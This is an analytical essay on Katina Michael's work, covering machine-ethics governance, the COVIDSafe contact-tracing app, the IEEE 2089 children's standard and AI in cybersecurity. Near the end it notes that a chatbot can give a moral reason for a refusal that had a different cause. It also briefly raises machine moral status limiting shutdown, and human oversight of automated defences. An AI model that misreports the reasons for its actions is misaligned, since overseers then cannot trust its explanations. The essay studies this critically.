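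Cave and colleagues separate the factual problem a machine solves from the ethical one, which makes it easier to say how much ethics is involved. For example, a machine might estimate patients' blood sugar from a camera image and offer insulin whenever the level reaches a fixed threshold. The estimate is very difficult, but the ethical part is trivial because the designers have already fixed the rule. Similarly, predicting the fall is hard for the robot at the edge of the hole, but concluding that it should prevent the fall takes almost no reasoning, so "safety plus" is a fair description. The Andersons' programs have the harder ethical task of working out when a patient's health should outweigh the patient's right to decide.

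### Whether to build explicit agents

Most machines don't need to reason about ethics. Cave and colleagues gave the example of an automated factory that must shut down whenever a person walks in. Detecting the person may be difficult, but the designers can write the rule in advance. Ethical reasoning becomes useful when designers can neither write a complete rule nor list all the situations the machine may meet. A robot that reminds patients to take their medicine might benefit from it, because a reminder that helps one patient can intrude on another.

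Against this benefit Cave and colleagues set four risks.

1. The machine may fail, or someone may corrupt it. A mistake that would be minor in one driver becomes serious when every car from a large manufacturer makes it. A machine that is good at giving ethical explanations could also be good at persuading people to accept something wrong.
2. One set of values may crowd out others. Some philosophers think that every pair of actions can be ranked from better to worse. Others think that some pairs have no ranking, because the values at stake have no common measure. A machine must still act in such cases, and if its makers sell it worldwide, their way of breaking the tie spreads with it.
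3. The machine may come to have moral claims on people. If the abilities that let it reason about ethics also gave it interests that count, its owners might have no right to switch it off.
4. People may lose their own moral judgement. A nurse who always leaves the decision about medicine to the robot gets no practice, and will then have to take over in just the unusual cases that defeat the robot.

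The first risk should shrink as the machines improve, but the fourth grows, because people check a reliable machine less often. Cave and colleagues still saw good initial reasons to pursue the research, as long as the risks were managed, if necessary by restricting such machines to low-risk uses. The editors sounded more doubtful, writing that it was "by no means clear that we should build ethical machines", even if it were possible. Winfield had particular reason for caution, because he and Dieter Vanderelst had argued that the technique that makes a robot ethical may be especially easy to corrupt.

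### How to govern them

The editors' governance scheme starts with an ethical risk assessment, for which they recommended a British standard, BS 8611. To use an example that is not theirs, assessors might find that a program that recommends loans marks down applicants from certain postcodes, and with them certain ethnic groups. The makers would then redesign the program to remove or reduce the harm, and build in a secure log of its inputs, outputs and decisions, which the editors compared to an aircraft's flight recorder. If the program later turned someone down wrongly, investigators could use the log to find the fault and establish who is accountable.

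The editors called the assessment the cornerstone of the scheme, but it is also a weak point. Assessors find only the harms they think to look for, and many of them will work for the company that wants to sell the product. In another paper in the issue, Sarah Spiekermann and colleagues surveyed 124 engineers and found that many thought privacy and security important, but did not enjoy working on them and struggled with their organisations. So good intentions among engineers are not enough, and the scheme needs outsiders with the power to require changes. The editors called for strong regulation of the machines whose ethical decisions matter most, and admitted that much of that regulation did not yet exist.

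For explicit agents, a panel of users, ethicists, lawyers and civil society representatives would also scrutinise the machine's ethical rules, or its training cases if it learned the rules. The machine would log every ethical decision so that people could understand the reasons for it. It would then serve a probationary period, rather like a newly qualified doctor, while reviewers, perhaps the same panel, examined all its ethical decisions. If it passed, investigators would return to examining only accidents and near misses. The editors don't specify how long the probation should last or what standard the machine must meet, so a company could end the probation whenever it liked.

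Among the issue's other papers, Greg Adamson and colleagues listed about 50 IEEE activities related to ethics, and Wendell Wallach and Gary Marchant proposed committees to coordinate the oversight of AI and robotics. The Andersons and Vincent Berenz described a robot for the care of older people, and Paul Bremner and colleagues updated the design of Winfield's robots so that people could inspect and verify their reasoning. Arisa Ema and colleagues drew lessons for governance from an online row over fan fiction in Japan. Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues wrote about the trolley problem, the thought experiment about whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The editors did not want the trolley problem to influence the design of driverless cars, because no machine could reliably recognise such a choice on a real road, but they accepted its value at a statistical level. For example,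 a bull bar protects the people in a car at the expense of pedestrians, and over many thousands of cars the effect is visible in the number of deaths.

### The endoscopic capsule

Michael also co-wrote one of the papers, *Engineering-Based Design Methodology for Embedding Ethics in Autonomous Robots* (Robertson, Abbas and colleagues, 2019), which offers a method for the redesign stage. She and her colleagues applied it to an endoscopic capsule, which a patient swallows so that its camera can send out pictures of the gut. They compared two versions. In the first, a doctor studies the pictures, decides whether to stop the capsule or release a drug, and operates it by remote control. In the second, which is hypothetical, a computer system outside the body makes the diagnosis and both decisions.

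The method begins with co-design, in which patients, doctors, manufacturers and regulators join the engineers as partners before clinical trials start. The engineers treat patients as experts on their own experience. The next step is to judge the resulting design. A common form of risk assessment multiplies the probability of each failure by the harm it would do. Robertson and colleagues objected that designers overlook some hazards and weaknesses, and that experts struggle to justify the probabilities they supply. They replaced this calculation with a measure of the end-user's exposure, which Lindsay Robertson, the lead author, had worked on in a 2017 doctoral thesis.

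Exposure is a count of weak points. The analyst writes down what the system needs in order to deliver its output, using the logical words AND and OR. A much simplified capsule, not taken from the paper, might have this formula:

picture = camera AND transmitter AND (receiver 1 OR receiver 2)

E1 is the number of single failures that stop the output. Here it is 2, because losing either the camera or the transmitter stops the picture. E2 is the number of pairs of failures that stop the output, leaving out parts already counted in E1. Here it is 1, the loss of both receivers. Adding a spare transmitter would lower E1 to 1 and raise E2 to 2. For an output from an autonomous machine that could threaten someone's life, Robertson and colleagues thought it reasonable to require both numbers to be zero.

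Neither capsule comes close, because the battery, lights, camera, image software and transmitter are single points of failure in both. The autonomous version adds an internet connection and a remote diagnostic system. Robertson and colleagues used the analysis to suggest that equipment outside the body could power the capsule by induction, making it less dependent on its battery, and could send commands through the same power signal. They also warned that the internet connection gives attackers a way in that the designer largely can't control.

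They then proposed two rules for autonomous systems in general. First, designers should narrow what the machine may decide until they can show that it decides as an ethical human would. Second, the machine's exposure should be no greater than that of a non-autonomous version. They judged that the capsule could probably meet the first rule, because it has only two decisions to make. They gave no totals for exposure, but by their account the capsule very probably breaks the second rule, because it keeps most of the ordinary capsule's weak points and adds more.

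The measure deliberately ignores probability, so a part that fails once a century counts the same as one that fails every week. It also defines failure as not delivering the output. For this capsule, that is often the mild outcome, because a capsule that releases nothing passes through the patient. Releasing the drug in the wrong place could be much worse, but the measure doesn't count it unless the analyst includes correct release in the definition of the output.

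Robertson and colleagues also argued that a human operator lowers exposure, because the person and the machine would both have to fail before the patient suffered. This conflicts with their own analysis of the first capsule, in which the doctor is a single point of failure for the release of the drug. A human operator provides this protection only if they can catch the machine's mistakes.

Robertson and colleagues described the paper as "conceptual in nature". They drew on their own experience and on interviews with experts, but reported no design sessions with patients and no trial of an autonomous capsule. Their practical suggestions came from the exposure analysis, which engineers could have done by themselves. They did not test the main promise of co-design, that involving patients would change the design.

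### Explicit agents in use

When the issue came out in March 2019, the editors knew of no explicit ethical agent in real-world use and thought such machines were neither inevitable nor imminent. By Moor's definition, they are now common. Chatbots built on language models discuss ethical dilemmas and give moral reasons for refusing requests. This makes the panel's scrutiny of training cases more urgent but harder, because a language model learns from far more text than any panel could read. The editors also warned that a machine might learn a principle that fails outside its original context, so a panel would have to test the trained model in unfamiliar situations as well as examine its training data.

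The editors are still right that people should be able to understand each ethical decision, but a chatbot's own explanations are not enough for that. Cave and colleagues pointed out that a machine's explanations are only "just-so" stories unless they reflect, at least to some degree, the reasoning that produced the decision. A language model can give a good moral reason for a refusal that had a different cause, so a log of the model's words may leave out what led to the decision. The log is still worth keeping because it shows investigators what people asked the model and how it answered. Risk assessment, redesign and accident investigation apply to language models much as the editors described them. The probationary period needs more adjustment. No panel could read every ethical decision of a chatbot that answers millions of people, but reviewers could examine a sample during a limited release.

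## Contact tracing, children's services and AI, 2020–2026

In the special issue, Michael and her co-editors wanted companies to look for ethical harms before releasing a machine. The COVID-19 pandemic left little time for that, because in early 2020 governments wanted phone apps within weeks that would record whom people had met. Michael was soon commenting on one that millions of Australians were installing.

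### COVIDSafe

Contact tracers ask infected people whom they have been near, then phone those contacts and tell them to get tested or stay at home. This works badly when the contacts are strangers, since few people can name the passenger who sat beside them on a train. The Australian government launched the COVIDSafe app, modelled on Singapore's TraceTogether, on 26 April 2020 to fill this gap.

A phone running COVIDSafe used Bluetooth, a short-range radio, to look for other phones running the app. According to the Department of Health's *Report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021), each phone then stored the other's encrypted user ID with the date, time, signal strength and phone model. The department called this exchange a digital handshake. Signal strength was a rough guide to distance because radio signals weaken as they travel, but walls and bodies weaken them too.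 The app deleted each handshake after 21 days. If a user tested positive and agreed, the app sent the stored handshakes to a national database, where software identified people who had been within 1.5 metres of the user for at least 15 minutes. State health officials could then phone them.

Ten days before the launch, Michael and Roba Abbas, a lecturer at the University of Wollongong, published *The coronavirus contact tracing app won't log your location* (2020). They accepted that the app would not record where people were, but argued that it would show whom they spent time with, and that anyone who combined this with other data could infer the place. For example, a recorded contact with a pharmacist at work would place someone in the pharmacy. They also objected that outsiders could not audit Singapore's app and that it left a government authority in control of people's contacts. They wanted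 any such app to have a limited life.

Abbas and Michael asked how the government apps would compare with the system that Google and Apple were proposing, but did not choose between them. In the Google–Apple system, an infected user's phone publishes the random codes it has been broadcasting, and every other phone checks whether it has received any of them. Because the matching happens on the phones, no central office learns who met whom. Abbas and Michael distrusted companies as well as governments, because both had broken their own rules and used data they already held for new purposes.

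Three days after COVIDSafe's launch, Michael told a student reporter that the app's designers had left out disabled people, people with cognitive impairments and people from non-English-speaking backgrounds (Mansfield, 2020, *COVIDSafe app overlooks vulnerable communities*). She had tried to register herself, but the app accepted only Australian phone numbers and hers was foreign. She blamed poor co-design.

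The government based its case for the app on speed and consent. Prime Minister Scott Morrison asked Australians to download it as "national service", and more than two million did within 24 hours, according to Power in *Australia's COVIDsafe to Singapore's TraceTogether*. The minister Stuart Robert told The New Daily (2020), in *Coronavirus tracing app will not track people's locations*, that the app would reveal only that two people had been close together, because their location was "irrelevant". In May, Parliament restricted use of the data to contact tracing, with narrow exceptions such as prosecuting misuse. It also banned employers from requiring the app and made the government delete the data once the app was no longer needed.

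### Why the app found so few people

COVIDSafe protected privacy fairly well but did little for public health. Abt Associates' *Evaluation of the Operation and Effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2021), which the health department commissioned, covered the three states with the most cases. In New South Wales, it had figures for 205 people the app flagged. Of these, 126 were not close contacts, 62 were close contacts tracers already knew about, and only 17 were new. The app found nobody new in Victoria or Queensland. *Effectiveness evaluation of digital contact tracing for COVID-19 in New South Wales* found that the 17 were less than 0.1% of the state's close contacts and that public health staff there did not find the app useful.

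Low use explains much of this, because the app could record a meeting only if both people were running it. In Victoria, 1,833 of 12,609 infected people (15%) said they used it. If their contacts used it at the same rate, it could have recorded only about 2% of their meetings (0.15 × 0.15). Doubling its use would have raised that to about 9%.

Collecting handshakes centrally also hurt COVIDSafe, because Apple stopped apps from running Bluetooth constantly in the background if they were going to move the data off the phone. Abt still called the app the correct tool given what its developers knew at launch, and praised them for producing it in weeks.

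The health department blamed the disappointing results largely on Australia's success in suppressing the virus, which left the app few cases to trace. That is a fair explanation for the 2020 results, but not for the later ones. Infected users had uploaded their data 779 times by 15 May 2021, and did so only 13 more times before the government closed the app on 16 August 2022, although Australia had its largest outbreaks in those 15 months. By then the states were relying on QR codes that people scanned at shops and restaurants. The Department of Health and Aged Care's *Fourth and final report on the operation and effectiveness of COVIDSafe* (2023) records 7.9 million registrations, 792 uploads and 2,829 potential close contacts in total. RMIT's *Why did this $21 million COVID-tracing app fail?* credits the app with finding two infected people whom manual tracers had missed.

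Britain switched from its own centralised design to the Google–Apple system in June 2020, the research group PETRAS (2020) reported, while Australia ruled out the same change, according to Chugh's *By persisting with COVIDSafe, Australia risks missing out*. One evaluation, which the New Zealand Ministry of Health (2024) cites, estimated that the app for England and Wales prevented about a million cases and 9,600 deaths in its first year. Britain had far more infections than Australia, so comparing the two apps exaggerates the advantage of Britain's design. The estimate still shows that a contact-tracing app could be worth having.

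Australia addressed several of Abbas and Michael's worries. The app's builder published the source code 12 days after the launch, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *COVIDSafe helps slow the spread of COVID-19*. The health department deleted the data within seven weeks of the app's closure, and the privacy regulator found that the department had met its obligations. Public scrutiny of the app's results was poorer. The government was late with the first six-monthly report required by law, and iTnews' *Govt forced to release overdue COVIDSafe report* describes how documents about the evaluation were released under freedom of information law. The worry about new uses of the data was better founded in Singapore, where the government admitted in January 2021 that police could obtain TraceTogether data for criminal investigations.

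Michael's complaint about co-design was partly right. The app's problems went well beyond the groups she named, and reaching all of them would not have fixed the iPhone problem. But the app also served contact tracers badly. The privacy rules stopped them from downloading its data, so they had to read each record on a screen and type it into their own systems. Abt recommended that the government keep involving them in user testing. The strict safeguards Michael wanted also made more work for overworked public health staff.

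### A standard for children's services

From 2019 to 2021 Michael chaired the working group that wrote IEEE 2089-2021, a standard for digital services that children use or are likely to use. Beeban Kidron, founder of the children's rights charity 5Rights Foundation, was vice chair, and Ali Hessami was technical editor. IEEE (2021) lists 26 members of the group. Eleven people voted on the standard, and six of them, including Michael, were in the working group.

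The standard applies to everyone under 18 and builds on five rights that the charity developed with young people. Children should be able to remove what they have put online and know what happens to their information. They should get safety and support when something goes wrong. They should be able to use a service consciously, without designs that keep them hooked, and they should learn how digital technology works.

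Michael told IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2022) that the standard describes a process for organisations, rather than hardware or protocols. The organisation first investigates how the product affects children, including through misuse and unintended side effects. The team must consult a panel of stakeholders and find ways to hear from a diverse range of children and parents. Michael calls this kind of investigation a child rights impact assessment, while the standard's term is "impact exploration".

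The team enters what it finds in an age appropriate register. Suppose a video app automatically plays one clip after another. The team would record the feature, the setting (a 12-year-old alone at night), the likely harm (lost sleep), its scale, the possible remedies and the name of the person responsible. Engineers would then judge whether the risk was tolerable, choose a remedy, test it with children and record the result. In this case they would have little to decide, because the standard requires companies to turn off by default the persuasive features that push engagement. It also forbids companies to profile children for targeted advertising.

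Much still depends on the company's honesty, because it fills in its own register and decides which risks are tolerable. It does not have to hire an outside expert or have the work checked by people who didn't do it, and it only has to "consider" publishing the register. The editors' 2019 scheme for ethical risk assessment had the same weakness.

### Standards and the pacing problem

Technology often changes faster than the law, which is known as the pacing problem. Michael regards technical standards as soft law. In a talk abstract that Technology and Society published in May 2026, she argued that standards can have "the most immediate effect" on the problem because companies develop products so quickly.

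The history of her own standard does not support this. IEEE approved the project on 13 June 2019 and published the standard on 30 November 2021, almost two and a half years later. Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, which Kidron had pushed for in the House of Lords, has statutory backing. It came into force in September 2020 and gave companies a year to comply, so British companies had binding rules on children's data before the standard existed. Australia's parliament was faster still, taking about a week in November 2024 to pass a law requiring social media platforms to keep under-16s from having accounts. The law took effect in December 2025, with fines of up to A$49.5 million.

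Statutes can also be blocked in court, as California's own age-appropriate design law was in 2023, a year after it passed and before it was due to take effect. A voluntary standard avoids that risk because nobody has to follow it, but this is also the main objection to it. IEEE describes the use of its standards as "wholly voluntary". Companies that earn money by holding children's attention have the most to lose by adopting this standard, so the first to adopt it are likely to be those that cause the least harm. Michael's abstract gives no figures on how many companies have adopted it.

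Her claim is more convincing as a claim about detail than about speed. A minimum-age law does not show engineers how to design a service for the 16-year-olds it lets in, but the standard does. Buyers can also make the standard binding by contract. A school system, for example, could refuse to buy software from any company that did not conform, without waiting for legislation. According to *IEEE 2089 Age Appropriate Digital Services for Children*, by Michael, Ha and colleagues, Michael also worked on a European document that adapts the standard to EU policies and regulations. Used this way, the standard helps companies carry out the law, though IEEE warns that conforming to it does not prove compliance with any statute.

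### The paradoxes of AI

In June 2023 Michael, Abbas and George Roussos, a computer scientist at Birkbeck College in London, introduced a special issue of *IEEE Transactions on Technology and Society* on AI and computer security. Their editorial, *AI in Cybersecurity* (2023), opens with three paradoxes. AI increases automation, but people must be more closely involved in interpreting its results (the automation paradox). It destroys jobs but creates others, including some helping the newly unemployed (the transition paradox). Generative AI takes away people's control over creative work but gives them new creative opportunities (the creativity paradox).

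In philosophy, a paradox is an argument that seems sound but leads to a conclusion that seems impossible. None of these three qualifies. The automation paradox comes closest. When a machine takes over the easy work, people are left with the hard cases, and the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had described much the same thing in 1983 as an irony of automation. This is surprising, but it stops being puzzling once one separates the amount of work from its difficulty. The transition paradox describes losses for some workers and gains for others, and what matters is how many people are in each group and whether those who gain compensate those who lose. The creativity paradox is an ordinary trade-off. An illustrator who uses an image generator gives up control over each line and gets many more drafts.

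The editorial's main case is a fourth paradox, the familiar dual-use problem that the same AI serves both defence and harm. A system that learns what normal network traffic looks like can spot an intruder. Attackers can use similar techniques to find a way in, or disturb the defender's model so that it malfunctions. A program that finds a flaw in a hospital's network benefits the hospital if its staff repair the flaw before criminals find it. The hospital faces no dilemma about running the program, but the people who decide whether to release it to everyone face a trade-off, and they need estimates of how quickly defenders and attackers would each use it.

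The choice of word matters because Michael and her colleagues conclude that the contradiction has no simple solution. People can measure a trade-off and sometimes improve its terms, for example by giving defenders a new tool some months before anyone else, but they can do little about a contradiction. In the editorial's last version of the paradox, too much AI makes an organisation vulnerable and too little leaves it exposed. This implies that there is a right amount of AI, but the editorial gives no method for finding it.

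Its practical recommendations are sensible. Security staff should help decide what equipment an organisation buys, and should work through attack scenarios. Governments should consider the risks to households as well as to companies and the state. Above all, Michael, Abbas and Roussos want skilled people from several disciplines to stay in the loop, and reject a future in which AI fights AI without them. They mention an estimate that detection programs are 99% accurate, and suggest that a person may catch the crucial 1% they miss.

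That hope depends on what the person looks at. An analyst who examines only the machine's alerts will never see the attacks it missed, which are in the traffic it classified as harmless. Finding them would take separate checks, such as random samples of that traffic. The editorial also describes programs that detect odd traffic in milliseconds, far too quickly for a person to approve each response, so in many cases people will have to set the machine's limits beforehand and review its actions later. The three also argue that humans must stay involved because making meaning is "a uniquely human function". Accountability is a stronger reason, since somebody has to answer for shutting down a hospital's network, regardless of what machines can understand.

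In the editorial, Michael and her colleagues mostly raise questions about the larger dangers of AI. They cite the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno's comparison of AI with the atomic bomb, mention the 2023 calls for a pause in AI development, and ask what the consequences might be if AI were "left unchecked". They also ask whether countries should compete to build the best AI for attacking one another's infrastructure, and warn of self-replicating code that changes its behaviour as it spreads. They do not endorse a pause, but they call for new forms of international governance. In 2023 they thought automated cyberwarfare was still some way from being an everyday reality. AI agents can now find and exploit weaknesses largely by themselves, which makes it more urgent to decide where to keep people in the loop. Michael still uses the framework, and one of her May 2026 talk abstracts repeats the three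 opening paradoxes almost word for word.

### From public interest technology to medical devices

At Arizona State University, Michael directed the Society Policy Engineering Collective and was founding chair of a master's degree in public interest technology. She uses that term for technology whose makers pursue principles as well as profit. Her approach also involves building systems with the people who will live with them. As she said of COVIDSafe, "the future is participatory."

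She also recognises that good intentions do not determine how people will use a technology. In her review of Jeremy Weissman's *The Crowdsourced Panopticon*, Michael (2023) accepted that social media might look like a tool for empowering the public. But companies, governments and police, with their lawyers and large budgets, can use the same networks to watch people and gather evidence without a warrant.

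In 2021 Michael published a paper on ADAPTER, a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop a device inside the body that would help soldiers adjust their body clocks and avoid diarrhoea. She applied the ELSI approach, which examines a technology's ethical, legal and social implications during its development. The device makes the worry from her implant research more acute, because soldiers are used to obeying orders and may not feel free to refuse. An early review could lead to a real off switch for the soldier, or to limits on commanders' access to the data. It could also make a doubtful project look respectable, particularly if the reviewers have no power to stop it.

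Michael makes a similar case to civilian companies in another of the May 2026 abstracts. She argues that young medical technology companies treat ethical, legal and social questions as compliance issues to deal with late, when they should be part of the design. She wants founders to ask from the outset who looks after patients' data, whether the software is biased, whether anyone can explain its decisions, who is responsible for them and how to protect vulnerable users. She says companies that do this earn trust faster, have an easier time with regulators and grow with fewer problems.

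COVIDSafe is good evidence for this argument's claim about timing. The choice to send handshakes to a central database brought the app into conflict with Apple's restrictions, and later updates could only work around that conflict. The commercial claim is weaker, because the abstract offers no data showing that companies that start with ethics do better, and some will not. A company that makes glucose monitors might earn more by selling its users' readings than by protecting them. Appealing to its commercial interest would give it no reason to stop, so patients would need a law that forbids the sale.
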